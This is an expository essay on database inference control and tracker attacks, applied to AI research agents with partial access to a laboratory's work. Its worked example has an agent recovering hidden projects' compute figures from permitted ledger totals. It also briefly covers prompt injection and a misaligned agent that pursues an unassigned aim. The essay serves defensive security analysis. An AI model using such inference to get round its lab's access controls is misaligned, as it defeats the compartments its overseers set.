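# Inference control in multilevel secure databases and what it implies for AI research agents with partial access

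## Classified databases and the inference problem

Inference control is the part of database security that tries to stop users from deducing information they are not allowed to see from information they are. It developed around census-style databases, which publish totals and hide individual records, and military databases, whose users hold different clearances. In both, a user who receives only permitted answers can still deduce a protected fact. Database researchers call this the inference problem, and they worked on it most intensely from the 1970s to the 1990s. A laboratory that lets an AI system read some of its research but not the rest faces a version of the same problem.

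### Tables, keys and labels

Most of the databases in this literature are relational, which means they store information in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as an employee or a project, and each column holds one attribute of it. One column, or a combination of columns, serves as the key, whose value is different in every row and so identifies a single row. A foreign key is a column whose values are keys of another table. If a table of projects has a column for the project leader's employee number, that column is a foreign key into the table of employees. A query can use it to list each project with its leader's name, which is called a join. Joins make relational databases useful, but they also cause much of the inference problem.

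A multilevel secure database adds security labels to the data and shows users only what their clearance covers. The invented table below lists a defence contractor's projects, and each row has its own label.

| Project (key) | Subject | Leader (foreign key) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Weather sensors | 104 | Unclassified |
| P2 | Radio relay | 117 | Confidential |
| P3 | Hull coating | 104 | Secret |
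| P4 | Signal decoding | 131 | Secret, compartment A |

A label consists of a level and a set of compartments. The US military uses four levels: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The set of compartments is often empty, and people gain admission to compartments one by one. Sandhu explains in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) that one label "dominates" another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. For example, Top Secret with compartment A dominates Secret with compartment A. Top Secret with compartment A and Secret with compartment B are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other.

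A clearance is a label on a person. Someone with a Top Secret clearance and no compartments can therefore read P1, P2 and P3 but not P4, although P4 is only Secret. The number of possible labels grows fast as categories are added. Sandhu reports a scheme based on military practice with four levels and eight categories, which allows 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, though only 21 were in use. Researchers usually reduce these labels to LOW, for what a given user may see, and HIGH, for what lies above or outside that user's clearance.

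The standard rules for enforcing labels go back to Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a report for the research corporation MITRE. Write λ(s) for the label of a running program s and λ(o) for the label of a file, table or row o. In Sandhu's streamlined version the rules are:

- **No reading up.** Program s may read o only if λ(s) dominates λ(o).
- **No writing down.** Program s may write to o only if λ(o) dominates λ(s).

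The second rule, on writing, restricts programs rather than people. The model assumes that a person with a Secret clearance won't put secrets into an Unclassified memo, but it doesn't assume the same of that person's text editor. The editor might be a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while secretly doing something else. Running with Secret access, it could read P3 and copy it into an Unclassified file. The write rule blocks the copy. To write an Unclassified memo, the same person logs in at the Unclassified level, where the editor can't read P3. The rule still lets an Unclassified program write to a Secret row that it can't read, which may damage the row, so some systems let a program write only to data with the same label as its own.

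These rules are good for what they cover, but they apply to each access separately. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) pointed out in *Secure Databases* that even access controls that tracked where information had come from did not interpret the database's contents or keep a history of what users had already learned. They concluded that such controls were the wrong tool for the database security problem.

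### Disclosure, inference and aggregation

The fullest survey of the multilevel work is *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the National Computer Security Center, the US body responsible for the government's computer security standards. They distinguish two ways information can leak. In the first, direct disclosure, the system gives HIGH data to a LOW user. For example, if a query by someone with a Confidential clearance returns row P3, either the label or the software is at fault.

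In inference, the user deduces the HIGH information, usually without full certainty. Suppose the contractor numbers its projects in order. A user with a Confidential clearance who sees P1, P2 and a new Unclassified project, P5, will guess that P3 and P4 exist, even though nobody mislabelled anything and the software followed both rules at every step.

Sushil Jajodia gives a numerical example in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, a workshop volume edited by Burns (1993). Attribute A is Unclassified, attribute B is Secret, and the database enforces a published constraint that A + B < 20. A user who reads that A is 15 then knows that B is below 5, though not its exact value. Whether that counts as a breach depends on what B measures.

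Another of Jajodia's examples involves joining two tables on project name. An Unclassified table lists employees and their projects, and a Secret table lists projects and their types. An Unclassified user asks for every employee whose project appears in both tables. The answer contains only employee names, which are all Unclassified, but it reveals whose projects have an entry in the Secret table. The system can prevent this by refusing to use any data above the user's level when it computes an answer. That remedy does not prevent the inferences from the gap in the project numbers or the constraint on A and B, because the user draws them without using any Secret data.

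Aggregation differs from inference, though writers often discuss them together. An aggregation problem exists when a collection is classified higher than any item in it, as with an agency telephone book whose individual entries are Unclassified. A related problem is data association, where two values, usually illustrated by names and salaries, are harmless apart but sensitive together. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel of the research institute SRI International, writing in the same volume as Jajodia, address this by putting employees in one Unclassified table, salaries in another, and only the pairs of keys that match them in a Secret table. Without the Secret table, there is no meaningful way to join the other two.

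Researchers never settled how aggregation and inference relate. In 1991, Jajodia counted aggregation as one kind of inference problem. Ashby and colleagues treat inference as a vulnerability and aggregation as a type of classification rule, which an organisation often adopts to make some inference harder. The second view seems more useful because whoever writes the rule must then say which fact it protects. For example, it is hard to know how many of an agency's telephone numbers are too many without knowing whether the secret is the agency's size or one employee's name.

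### Why inference is not a covert channel

Security engineers already knew that information could leak past the two Bell–LaPadula rules through covert channels, which carry signals through something that nobody meant for communication. In Sandhu's example, a Trojan horse running at the Secret level either takes up much of the computer's memory or leaves it free. An Unclassified program requests memory and sees whether the system grants it. Each request reveals some information about what the Secret program is doing, and with suitable coding the two programs can pass data without error despite noise from other users' activity. Sandhu puts the possible rate as high as several million bits per second where nobody has tried to limit it.

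Researchers call a specific route from permitted data to a protected fact an inference "channel", which is easy to confuse with a covert channel. A covert channel needs two active parties, one HIGH and one LOW, who share an encoding. Inference needs only one party, at LOW, who draws on LOW data that people entered in the course of ordinary, honest work. Ashby and colleagues add that an inference succeeds whether or not the HIGH fact is in the database, whereas a covert channel can carry only HIGH data that are present.

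Engineers can counter a covert channel by removing the Trojan horse, or by slowing down or disguising the shared resource, but these measures don't stop a user from drawing inferences from rows they are permitted to read. Inference control has to limit which rows the user may read or how the user may combine them.

### Two lines of research

The older line of work concerned statistical databases, which answer queries with counts, sums and averages over groups and are meant to hide individual records from all ordinary users. The concern is privacy, and the attacks are mostly arithmetic. Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, describes one that uses three averages. With illustrative salaries in thousands of dollars, persons 1, 2 and 3 average 52, for a total of 156. Persons 2, 3, 4 and 5 average 45, for a total of 180, and persons 4 and 5 average 41, for a total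 of 82. Subtracting the second total from the first and adding the third gives 156 − 180 + 82 = 58, which is the exact salary of person 1. Every query covered at least two people. Refusing queries about very small groups does not stop attacks of this general kind, and trackers, the best-known refinement, systematically get around such refusals.

In a multilevel database, by contrast, LOW users can read individual records, and some users are allowed to read everything. The risk is that LOW users may be able to infer HIGH records by combining LOW ones with what they know about the subject. These inferences are more often logical than arithmetical, and they often depend on facts that aren't stored in any table.

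Dorothy Denning worked on both statistical and multilevel databases. In *An Evolution of Views*, Denning (1992) recalls that she had spent several years at Purdue University studying inference in statistical databases when Marvin Schaefer invited her to join the steering committee of a 1982 Air Force study of multilevel databases. She was glad of the chance to see whether her earlier work would apply.

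- **From about 1970.** Statisticians and computer scientists study how published totals expose individuals. Denning and others work out the main attacks on statistical databases by the end of the decade. Separately, Bell and LaPadula publish their model in March 1973.
- **1982.** The Air Force Summer Study meets at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Thuraisingham, in *Data and Applications Security*, a 2003 retrospective, dates most of the development of secure database systems from this meeting.
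- **Mid-1980s.** SRI International begins a multilevel database called SeaView, and Honeywell begins one called Lock Data Views. Inference becomes a research topic in its own right.
- **1986 to 1988.** Denning circulates a preliminary note on inference in multilevel databases. Matthew Morgenstern at SRI, Bhavani Thuraisingham at Honeywell and Thomas Hinke at the contractor TRW publish early methods for detecting or controlling it.
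- **1988 to 1994.** An Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, sponsors a series of six small workshops, where about twenty people at a time from SRI, MITRE, George Mason University, Oracle and elsewhere compare unfinished work. In 1990 Thuraisingham, by then at MITRE, proves that the general inference problem is unsolvable.
- **1996.** The National Computer Security Center publishes its survey as the first of five volumes on secure databases. Ashby and Jajodia wrote the first version at MITRE, and Gary Smith, Stan Wisseman and David Wichers of Arca Systems wrote the final one. The third volume, by Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), carries the date of May.

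Histories differ about when the second line of research started to matter. *Database Security* (2010) describes inference research up to 1990 as focused on statistical databases. That is probably fair by volume, and Jajodia said much the same in 1991, but the papers of 1986 to 1988 had already treated multilevel inference as a distinct problem.

### What the standards and the research left out

While this research was going on, the US government was grading the security of computer systems using the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* reports that the first draft appeared in May 1982 and the orange version in August 1983. The grades ran from D, for systems that met no higher standard, to A1, which required verified protection of data.

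None of these grades required any protection against inference, and neither did the later documents that extended the Criteria to networks (1987) and databases (1991). Ashby and colleagues explain that an evaluator examines a product, while the risk of inference depends on the values a customer later loads into it, how the customer arranges the tables, and what the customer's own policy classifies as secret. They therefore assign inference control to those who build, buy and accredit each system. The 1991 document also omitted it because no technique had yet won broad acceptance. The reasoning is sound, but it meant that even the highest grade gave buyers no assurance about inference. According to the survey, an A1 system is no more effective against badly chosen labels than one graded B1, the lowest grade that enforces labels.

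The research also had a limit concerning need-to-know, the rule that a person must have both a clearance and a task that calls for the information. Formal need-to-know works through compartments. An authority admits a person to compartment A, the label records it, and the system enforces it. Informal need-to-know applies among people who already hold the right clearance. For a paper document, whoever holds it decides whether a colleague has a reason to read it. On a computer, the owner of a file usually grants or withholds access at their discretion.

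The penalties show that the government took formal access controls more seriously than informal need-to-know rules. Revealing classified information to someone without the required clearance or compartment access can mean prison. Breaking an informal need-to-know rule may get an employee fired or sued, but it normally doesn't count as a compromise of classified information, because the recipient was trustworthy anyway.

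Gary Smith argued at the 1989 workshop that real need-to-know rules don't fit well with either levels and compartments or user discretion. Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, reports one of his examples, in which managers may see salaries only for people below them in the chain of command. Levels and compartments can't readily express this rule, and user discretion would let managers pass the permission on, which they must not be able to do. Smith wanted a separate mechanism controlled by administrators.

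Inference research did not address informal need-to-know in either form. Ashby and colleagues wrote in 1996 that work on inference and aggregation had so far dealt exclusively with the compromise of classified information, and their own survey covers little else. They note that companies also have proprietary secrets to protect, so a private laboratory could label its files and admit staff, or an AI agent, to named compartments. It could then at least state its problem in the terms of this literature. A laboratory that trusts everyone inside equally, and lets project leaders decide who needs what, is outside the cases the researchers studied. People and programs there can make the same deductions, but no facts are labelled HIGH, so a method that looks for routes from LOW data to HIGH data has no target.

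## AI research agents with partial access to a laboratory's work

A research agent is an AI system that reads a laboratory's files, runs experiments and reports results with limited supervision. An agent with access to only some of a laboratory's compartments may still be able to deduce things about the projects it can't read. How much that matters depends on what the laboratory wants to keep secret, and from whom.

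### What a laboratory protects

A laboratory's most obvious secret is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. These are large files that can stay on a few guarded servers, and nobody could deduce them from a job schedule. Algorithmic insights are more exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples are a new model architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a training recipe that needs less computing power. Each year, progress of this kind has roughly tripled what a given amount of computing can achieve.

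Insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are very small. Experts at RAND's workshop in May 2025 said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Knowing what doesn't work can also be valuable, because it saves a rival from trying it. Because some insights are so small, a few good clues may be enough to infer them.

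Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an adversary might obtain an insight, in nine categories ranging from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six, including shoulder surfing and drawing secrets out of employees in conversation. The experts worried most about people, especially staff who accidentally reveal something.

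AI assistants are on the list too. A coding assistant that can search a laboratory's whole codebase, or was trained on it, may reveal restricted code to someone who couldn't open the files directly. This is direct disclosure, because the assistant gives HIGH data to a LOW user. None of the 44 entries covers an insider who deduces an insight from records they are allowed to read. The nearest is model extraction, in which someone works out facts about a model from its answers. The RAND researchers also note that outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark results and response times, but they say much less about inference within the laboratory.

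They mainly recommend compartmentalization, which limits what a thief gains from any one break-in and how many people know everything. They also set out five security levels. Each level is matched to a stronger adversary than the last and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Adversary | Separation between projects | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | None | Minimal |
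| 2 | A lone professional with up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists, codewords and monitored transfers | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state agencies with up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys, and few or no shared databases | Changes how the organisation works |
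| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations, with up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, suppliers and staff | Severe, with no remote work and limits on travel |

Two of these measures affect agents that combine information. At level 3, the monitoring system raises an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one place. That could catch an agent collecting files, but it wouldn't catch one drawing conclusions from a table that everyone is allowed to read. Level 4 addresses such tables by removing databases shared between the most sensitive compartments. It also bans AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors.

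Compartmentalization limits what researchers can see of each other's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the level 5 rule that nobody may work in two top compartments at once, which hinders AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas. Their experts mostly agreed that strong measures improve security and are expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

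One of RAND's scenarios shows what happens when two compartments have to cooperate. Dr. Chen, who works on training data at a fictional company, needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the recipe into a shared chat channel. At level 3, a researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. An attacker who breaks into Dr. Chen's compartment then gets the summary but not the recipe. This is an improvement, but a summary that helps Dr. Chen choose data must reveal something about the recipe. The scenario leaves open the inference problem of how much of the recipe a well-informed reader could reconstruct from the summary.

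Evaluators face a similar problem when developers show them unreleased models. As of February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests such models, said it sorted information into six confidentiality levels and gave each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and they work in a secret copy of the code. METR also warns its staff that confirming it does *not* have access to a model "reveals information by exclusion". If staff routinely denied having access when they had none, refusing to comment would amount to an admission. The name of a calendar event can also reveal information, because it appears on the display outside a meeting room.

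### A laboratory with ten training projects

Suppose a laboratory runs ten training projects in three compartments, called Data, Architecture and Post-training (methods applied after a model's main training). It has two computing clusters, North and South. The table below gives invented figures for the computing each project used in October, in thousands of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI processor running for an hour).

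| Project | Compartment | Subject | Cluster | Chip-hours (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Data | Filtering web text | North | 40 |
| T2 | Data | Removing duplicates | North | 60 |
| T3 | Data | Synthetic mathematics | South | 30 |
| T4 | Data | Mixing data sources | South | 70 |
| T5 | Architecture | Larger standard model | North | 120 |
| T6 | Architecture | New attention design | South | 50 |
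| T7 | Architecture | Longer documents | North | 90 |
| T8 | Post-training | Learning from preferences | South | 20 |
| T9 | Post-training | Using software tools | North | 35 |
| T10 | Post-training | Following instructions | South | 25 |

An AI agent works in the Data compartment. It can read all the files of T1 to T4 and their full rows in this table. For the other six projects, it can see the code, compartment and cluster, but not the subject or chip-hours. Those hidden entries and the six projects' files are HIGH for this agent.

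The agent can also use three tables that all the compartments share, because the laboratory has to divide its chips and compare its models:

- **Compute ledger.** The agent can ask for total chip-hours over groups of projects. It can't ask for the figure of a single project outside its compartment.
- **Job schedule.** This lists each job's project code, cluster, start and end, so that teams can plan around one another.
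- **Evaluation results.** These give each new model's number, test date and benchmark scores, but not the project that trained it.

This arrangement would fit RAND's level 3. At level 4 the laboratory would have to cut back the shared tables or do without them.

Suppose that on 14 October a new model, M31, appears in the evaluation results with the laboratory's best score. The job schedule shows that only one training job, T6's, ended in the previous few days, so the agent concludes that M31 probably came from T6. It then looks up the October total for the South cluster in the ledger, which is 195. Its own compartment's projects there, T3 and T4, used 100, so T6, T8 and T10 together used 95, and T6 used at most that much. From the results of its own projects, the agent estimates that a model as good as M31 would normally take about 200. If T6 did all its training in October, the Architecture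 team has probably found a way to cut the compute needed by more than half.

The agent broke no rule and nobody mislabelled anything, yet the agent knows that a large gain exists and which team has it. It still doesn't know that T6 is about attention or that the true figure is 50, but what it knows may be enough to show a rival where to look. The laboratory therefore has to decide whether it is protecting the technique, the size of the gain or the fact that there is one, because a control that protects the technique may not protect the other two.

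The example assumes that the access controls work and that the agent's developers didn't train its model on the barred files, but either assumption can fail. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes a commercial AI platform on which a login gateway sometimes failed to tie a session to its workspace. When this happened, even without an attacker, the gateway continued with wider permissions instead of refusing access. A laboratory with this fault would need to fix the disclosure problem before inference became its main concern.

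### Old terms and new ones

Most of the terms in the database literature have a counterpart in this laboratory.

| Term | In a database | For the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person with a clearance, or a program running for one | The agent, the researcher it works for and any sub-agents it starts |
| Query | A request for rows, counts or sums | A table lookup, a file search, a call to a software tool or an experiment |
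| Answer | The data requested, or a refusal | The same, and also logs, error messages and experimental results |
| History | Earlier queries and their answers | Everything the agent has read in this session or kept in saved notes |
| Outside knowledge | What the user knows from elsewhere | What the model learned in training, and what it can find on the web |
| Collusion | Users who share their answers | Agents, or copies of one agent, that exchange messages or files |

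An agent's history may be easier to track than a human user's, since a laboratory can record every file the agent opens and every message it receives. That record becomes harder to use when the agent splits a task among sub-agents, because someone has to combine the sub-agents' records. Outside knowledge is a larger problem than it was with human users, because a model has learned from so much published research.

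Inference control carries over least well to experiments. A census analyst who guesses a person's income can usually check the guess only by querying the database again, but the agent in the Data compartment has its own chips. If it suspects that T6 is about attention, it can train a small model with a likely design and see whether the cost falls. No control on the shared tables would stop this, because the agent isn't querying them.

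### Three adversaries

The older literature mostly deals with one adversary, a LOW user who wants to learn a HIGH fact. With an agent there are at least three adversaries, and a control that works against one may be useless against another.

The person directing the agent is closest to the old database user. If the agent has wider clearance than this person, it may pass on files the person couldn't open, as in RAND's coding assistant example. The laboratory can prevent that by letting the agent read only what both of them may read, but the person could still use the agent to infer restricted information. For example, a researcher in the Data compartment could ask the agent to compare every new model with the job schedule each morning, a task few people would have the patience to do by hand.

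An outsider who obtains the agent's outputs starts with much less. The outsider might be a rival who reads the laboratory's papers and released code, or someone who can see the agent's web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) is a benchmark for the privacy risks of such searches, with 1,001 multi-step questions that draw on private documents and the open web. Even the Data compartment is HIGH to this adversary, so the risk lies in what the agent sends out. The outsider may also influence the agent by planting instructions in a web page that it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. If that works, the agent becomes something like a Trojan horse inside the laboratory, and the outsider can use covert channels as well as inference.

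Finally, the agent itself may be the adversary. It might infer T6's design during ordinary work and use it in a Data project, or it might pursue an aim nobody gave it. Published threat models cover this case less. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, assume that language models are unreliable but not malicious. The RAND researchers used a category for data theft by misaligned AI when they sorted their workshop notes, but their final list of 44 has no separate entry for it.

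The difference affects which controls are useful. A laboratory can check the agent's reports before passing them on, but this can't keep a fact from the agent, which has already inferred it. If the agent is the adversary, the laboratory has to limit what the agent can read and compute, or what it can do with what it has learned.

### Does the database precedent apply?

Researchers who work on permissions for AI agents have noticed the resemblance to databases but disagree about how far it goes. Tallam considers a workflow in which agents read sources d₁ to dⱼ, each with permission, and combine them into a result r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ). The difficulty is deciding whether the person who asked may see r. Tallam calls this "aggregation inference" and traces it to statistical databases and classified records. In the terminology of the older database work, it is mainly an inference problem rather than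 an aggregation problem.

Tallam gives three reasons why agents make the problem harder. The function f is now a neural network, whose behavior nobody has formally specified. The agent may find new sources as it works, so nobody can list them in advance. And the person who receives the result may not know which sources went into it. Tallam also cites an attack that split legitimate requests into subtasks that were individually harmless but together broke security policy, which succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

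For these reasons Tallam regards aggregation inference as "genuinely unsolved in the general case". System designers can still record which sources contributed to a result, forbid certain combinations and track how one result depends on another. Tallam's judgement seems right, but it applies to databases as well as agents. Thuraisingham proved in 1990 that the general inference problem for databases was unsolvable. Researchers went on to build controls for narrower cases, so a laboratory needs to know which narrower cases it has.

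Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, accept that permitted accesses can add up to forbidden knowledge. But they argue that two of the main database defences, checking each query against earlier ones and adding noise to answers, do not translate directly to agents that use many tools. Those defences were designed for a fixed set of data and statistical queries, whereas an agent gathers varied, changing material and combines it by reasoning in ordinary language.

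They also assessed ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements for agent systems. The mechanisms did worst on the requirement to limit what an agent can learn in total over a task. Eight of the ten families did nothing to meet it, and the other two, which track where information came from and where it goes, met it only in part.

Surapani and colleagues contrast their setting with statistical databases. Multilevel databases are a closer match, because their users also combined individual records with general knowledge. Even the statistical work may apply to parts of a laboratory. In the example, the compute ledger for October is a fixed table queried for sums, which is the setting the older defences assumed. The project files and experimental results are much more like what Surapani and colleagues describe. Their claim could therefore be true of most of what the agent reads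 but false of the ledger. It has to be checked one technique at a time.

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a working system that applies part of the older approach to agents. A gateway sits between an agent and a company's reporting database and gives each approved task a budget. It counts the distinct facts that the task and any sub-agents have used, and refuses a query that would exceed the limit. Repeating a request does not add to the count. In one of Wu's examples, a query selects three rows of a small table and returns two columns. The gateway counts six result values, twelve underlying facts that it read to produce them, and two facts about the query and its outcome.

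The system accepted only 55% of 40 test queries that a language model had written, and its queries used between 22 and 144 times the resources of direct ones. Wu states that it limits how much data the agent receives, not what the agent can deduce. Under the default settings, an agent can ask 64 yes-or-no questions about a hidden number, halving the range each time, and recover a 64-bit value exactly without exceeding its budget. Even a refusal gives the agent one bit of information. In the laboratory, such a gateway could count every total that the agent requests from the compute ledger, but it could not recognise that two of those totals together reveal the figure for T6.

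## Tracker attacks on permitted totals

Designers of statistical databases knew that users could combine permitted totals to work out a refused one, and many relied on a simple rule to prevent this. The rule restricts the size of the query set, which is the group of records that match a query's conditions. For a database of n records, the designers choose a number k, and the system answers only when the query set has between k and n − k records.

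The lower limit is there because a total over one person is that person's figure. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) explains that the upper limit is there because a user who gets the total for everyone and the total for everyone except one person can subtract to find that person's figure.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that these size limits almost always fail. Their attack uses a tracker, a query condition that lets a user compute a refused statistic from permitted ones.

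### Dodd's salary

Their example is an invented university college with 12 people. Salaries are in thousands of dollars and political contributions in dollars.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
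| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
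| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

Users can't search by name, but they can combine conditions on the other columns with "and", "or" and "not". Someone who knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science wants to find her salary. With k = 2, the system answers only for groups of 2 to 10 people. It refuses a query about female computer science professors, because Dodd is the only one, and a query about the other 11 people.

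In 1975 Jan Schlörer published a way around such limits, now called the individual tracker. The user splits the description of Dodd into A, "female", and B, "professor of computer science". The tracker is "A and not B", which matches the other four women. The system will answer queries about all five women, whose salaries total 90, and about those four, whose salaries total 75. The counts differ by one, so only Dodd fits the description, and she earns 90 − 75 = 15.

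Schlörer's original method used only counts, so the user had to guess a salary and test it. To test a guess of 25, the user counts the people who match either the tracker or "female and earning 25". The answer is 4, the same as for the tracker alone, so Dodd doesn't earn 25. With a guess of 15, the count rises to 5, so she earns 15. Palme got the salary in one step by using sums. If the groups in the subtraction are too small for the system to answer, the user can add the same unrelated people to both, and their figures cancel out.

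The individual tracker has two weaknesses. The user must know enough to single out the target. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science can't tell her from Irons, and learning that one of them earns 15 doesn't show which. The user also needs a new tracker for each person.

### One tracker for the whole database

The general tracker of Denning and colleagues removes both weaknesses. It is any condition T that matches between 2k and n − 2k records, and it doesn't have to describe the target at all. Write q(C) for the count or sum over the records that match a condition C. The user first finds the total over the whole database, which the system refuses to give directly, by adding two permitted answers:

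Q = q(T) + q(not T)

If C matches fewer than k records, the user can then compute its refused statistic:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

Every record falls into either T or "not T", so the two queries on the right together count every record at least once. They count the records in C twice because C is part of both. Subtracting Q leaves the total for C.

The size limits don't block these queries. T has at least 2k records, so "C or T" does too. C adds fewer than k records to T's maximum of n − 2k, so "C or T" has fewer than n − k. The same is true of "C or not T", because "not T" also has between 2k and n − 2k records.

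In the college, k = 2, so a general tracker must match between 4 and 8 people. The condition "male" matches 7. The user asks four queries.

| Query | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 7 | 104 |
| Not male | 5 | 90 |
| Female computer science professor, or male | 8 | 119 |
| Female computer science professor, or not male | 5 | 90 |

The first two rows give a total of 12 people and 194 in salaries. The number of female computer science professors is 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, and her salary is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15. The same tracker works for any other member of the college, and for contributions as well as salaries.

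The method also works for groups that are too large. The user applies the formula to everyone outside the group and subtracts the result from Q. For example, the system won't give the total contributions of men and professors together, because they make up 11 of the 12 people. The one person left out, Irons, gave $10 of the college's $1,195, so the others gave $1,185.

### Stricter limits

A designer could respond by raising k. If k is more than a quarter of n, no group can have both at least 2k and at most n − 2k records, so no general tracker exists. Denning and colleagues get around this with a double tracker, a pair of conditions T and U. Every record in T must also be in U, T must have between k and n − 2k records, and U must have between 2k and n − k. For a small group C, the formula is:

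q(C) = q(U) + q(C or T) − q(T) − q(U and not (C and T))

Subtracting q(T) from q(C or T) gives the total for the part of C outside T. Subtracting the last term from q(U) gives the total for the part inside T. Adding the two results gives q(C).

With k = 4, the college answers only for groups of 4 to 8 people. All four mathematicians are professors, so "mathematics" can serve as T and "professor" as U. To find Dodd's contribution, the user takes the professors' total of $1,150 and adds $950 for Dodd and the mathematicians. Subtracting $900 for the mathematicians and $1,150 for the last term leaves $50. (The last term equals the professors' total because Dodd isn't a mathematician.)

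Double trackers are possible up to k = n/3. Denning and colleagues didn't work out whether a similar general method exists for larger k, but they note that individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to n/2. The records therefore still aren't safe when k is so large that the system refuses most of the questions statisticians would want to ask.

### How common trackers are

Denning and colleagues proved that a database always has a general tracker if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 classes that a query can tell apart. The proof takes 4k records, with at least one from every class, and shows that some combination of the classes contains exactly 2k of those records. A condition that selects those classes matches at least 2k records in the full database and leaves out at least 2k, so it is a general tracker.

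Databases with fewer classes may or may not have a tracker. Suppose k = 2 and there are eight records, in classes of one, one, one and five. A tracker would have to match exactly four records, and no combination of these classes adds up to four.

Real records tend to be much more varied than that, which makes a database useful to researchers but also easy to attack. Schlörer took 100 records at random from a medical database and found that ten or fewer characteristics identified 98 of them. Someone who knows ten characteristics of a patient can look for an individual tracker by trying every way of splitting them, which takes at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. An attacker may find a general tracker just by guessing. Schlörer calculated that if all the values in each category are equally likely, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are general trackers.

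Restricting the form of the queries doesn't help much. If the system allows only conditions joined by "and", the user can still work out statistics for "or" and "not" by adding and subtracting answers. Friedman and Hoffman proposed that the system also check every group whose total a user could calculate from the answer. For unrestricted queries, however, a single sensitive entry can then block a whole table of statistics. Limits on overlap between queries stop trackers but also prevent most ordinary statistical work.

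Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep its records completely secret and also give exact statistics for any group a user chooses. Four years later, Denning and Schlörer still thought size limits were valuable when combined with other controls, but called them "easily subverted when used alone".

### The compute ledger

Suppose the laboratory applies a size limit to its October ledger, with n = 10 and k = 2. The agent in the Data compartment may ask for total chip-hours over any group of two to eight projects, and it can choose the group by project code, cluster or compartment. It can't ask about T6 alone.

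A general tracker must match between four and six projects. The North cluster has five, so "North" works as one. North used 345 thousand chip-hours and South used 195, for a total of 540. The agent then asks for "T6 or North", which covers six projects and totals 395. "T6 or South" matches the same projects as "South", because T6 runs there, so it totals 195. T6 therefore used 395 + 195 − 540 = 50 thousand chip-hours.

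The same tracker also works for a project inside it. T7 runs on North, and the totals are 345 for "T7 or North" and 285 for "T7 or South". Adding these and subtracting the combined total of both clusters gives T7's figure, 345 + 285 − 540 = 90. Once the agent has queried the two cluster totals, it needs only one new query per hidden project, so it can recover all six hidden figures with eight queries.

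The agent doesn't need a tracker here, because it knows the figures for its own projects. It can ask for the total of T1 and T6, get 90, and subtract T1's 40 to get 50 for T6. Denning and Schlörer warned that a total over two records may be sensitive for this reason. The size limit should count only the records that the user doesn't already know.

Suppose the laboratory counts only the six hidden projects, so n = 6, and keeps k = 2. There is no longer a general tracker, but there are double trackers, and a single subtraction is enough to find T6's usage. T6, T8 and T10 together used 95, and T8 and T10 together used 45, so T6 used 50.

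At k = 3, the ledger answers only for groups of exactly three hidden projects. The agent now needs four totals:

- T6, T8 and T9 used 105.
- T6, T8 and T10 used 95.
- T6, T9 and T10 used 110.
- T8, T9 and T10 used 80.

The first three totals add up to 310, which counts T6 three times and each of the others twice. Subtracting twice the last total leaves 150, which is three times T6's figure, so T6 used 50. With k = 4, the ledger couldn't answer any question about the hidden projects. No value of k both protects T6 and lets the agent choose its own totals.

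### Exact totals, free choice and fixed records

The attack on the ledger depends on three conditions, and the laboratory controls all of them to some extent.

The attack depends on exact totals, and a laboratory has good reason to keep them exact, since it uses the ledger to divide its chips. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), a guide to privacy engineering, recommends restricting queries rather than changing the answers when users need exact figures, but size limits are one such restriction and don't work here. Adding noise would make the simple subtractions inaccurate, but it would also make the figures somewhat less useful for planning.

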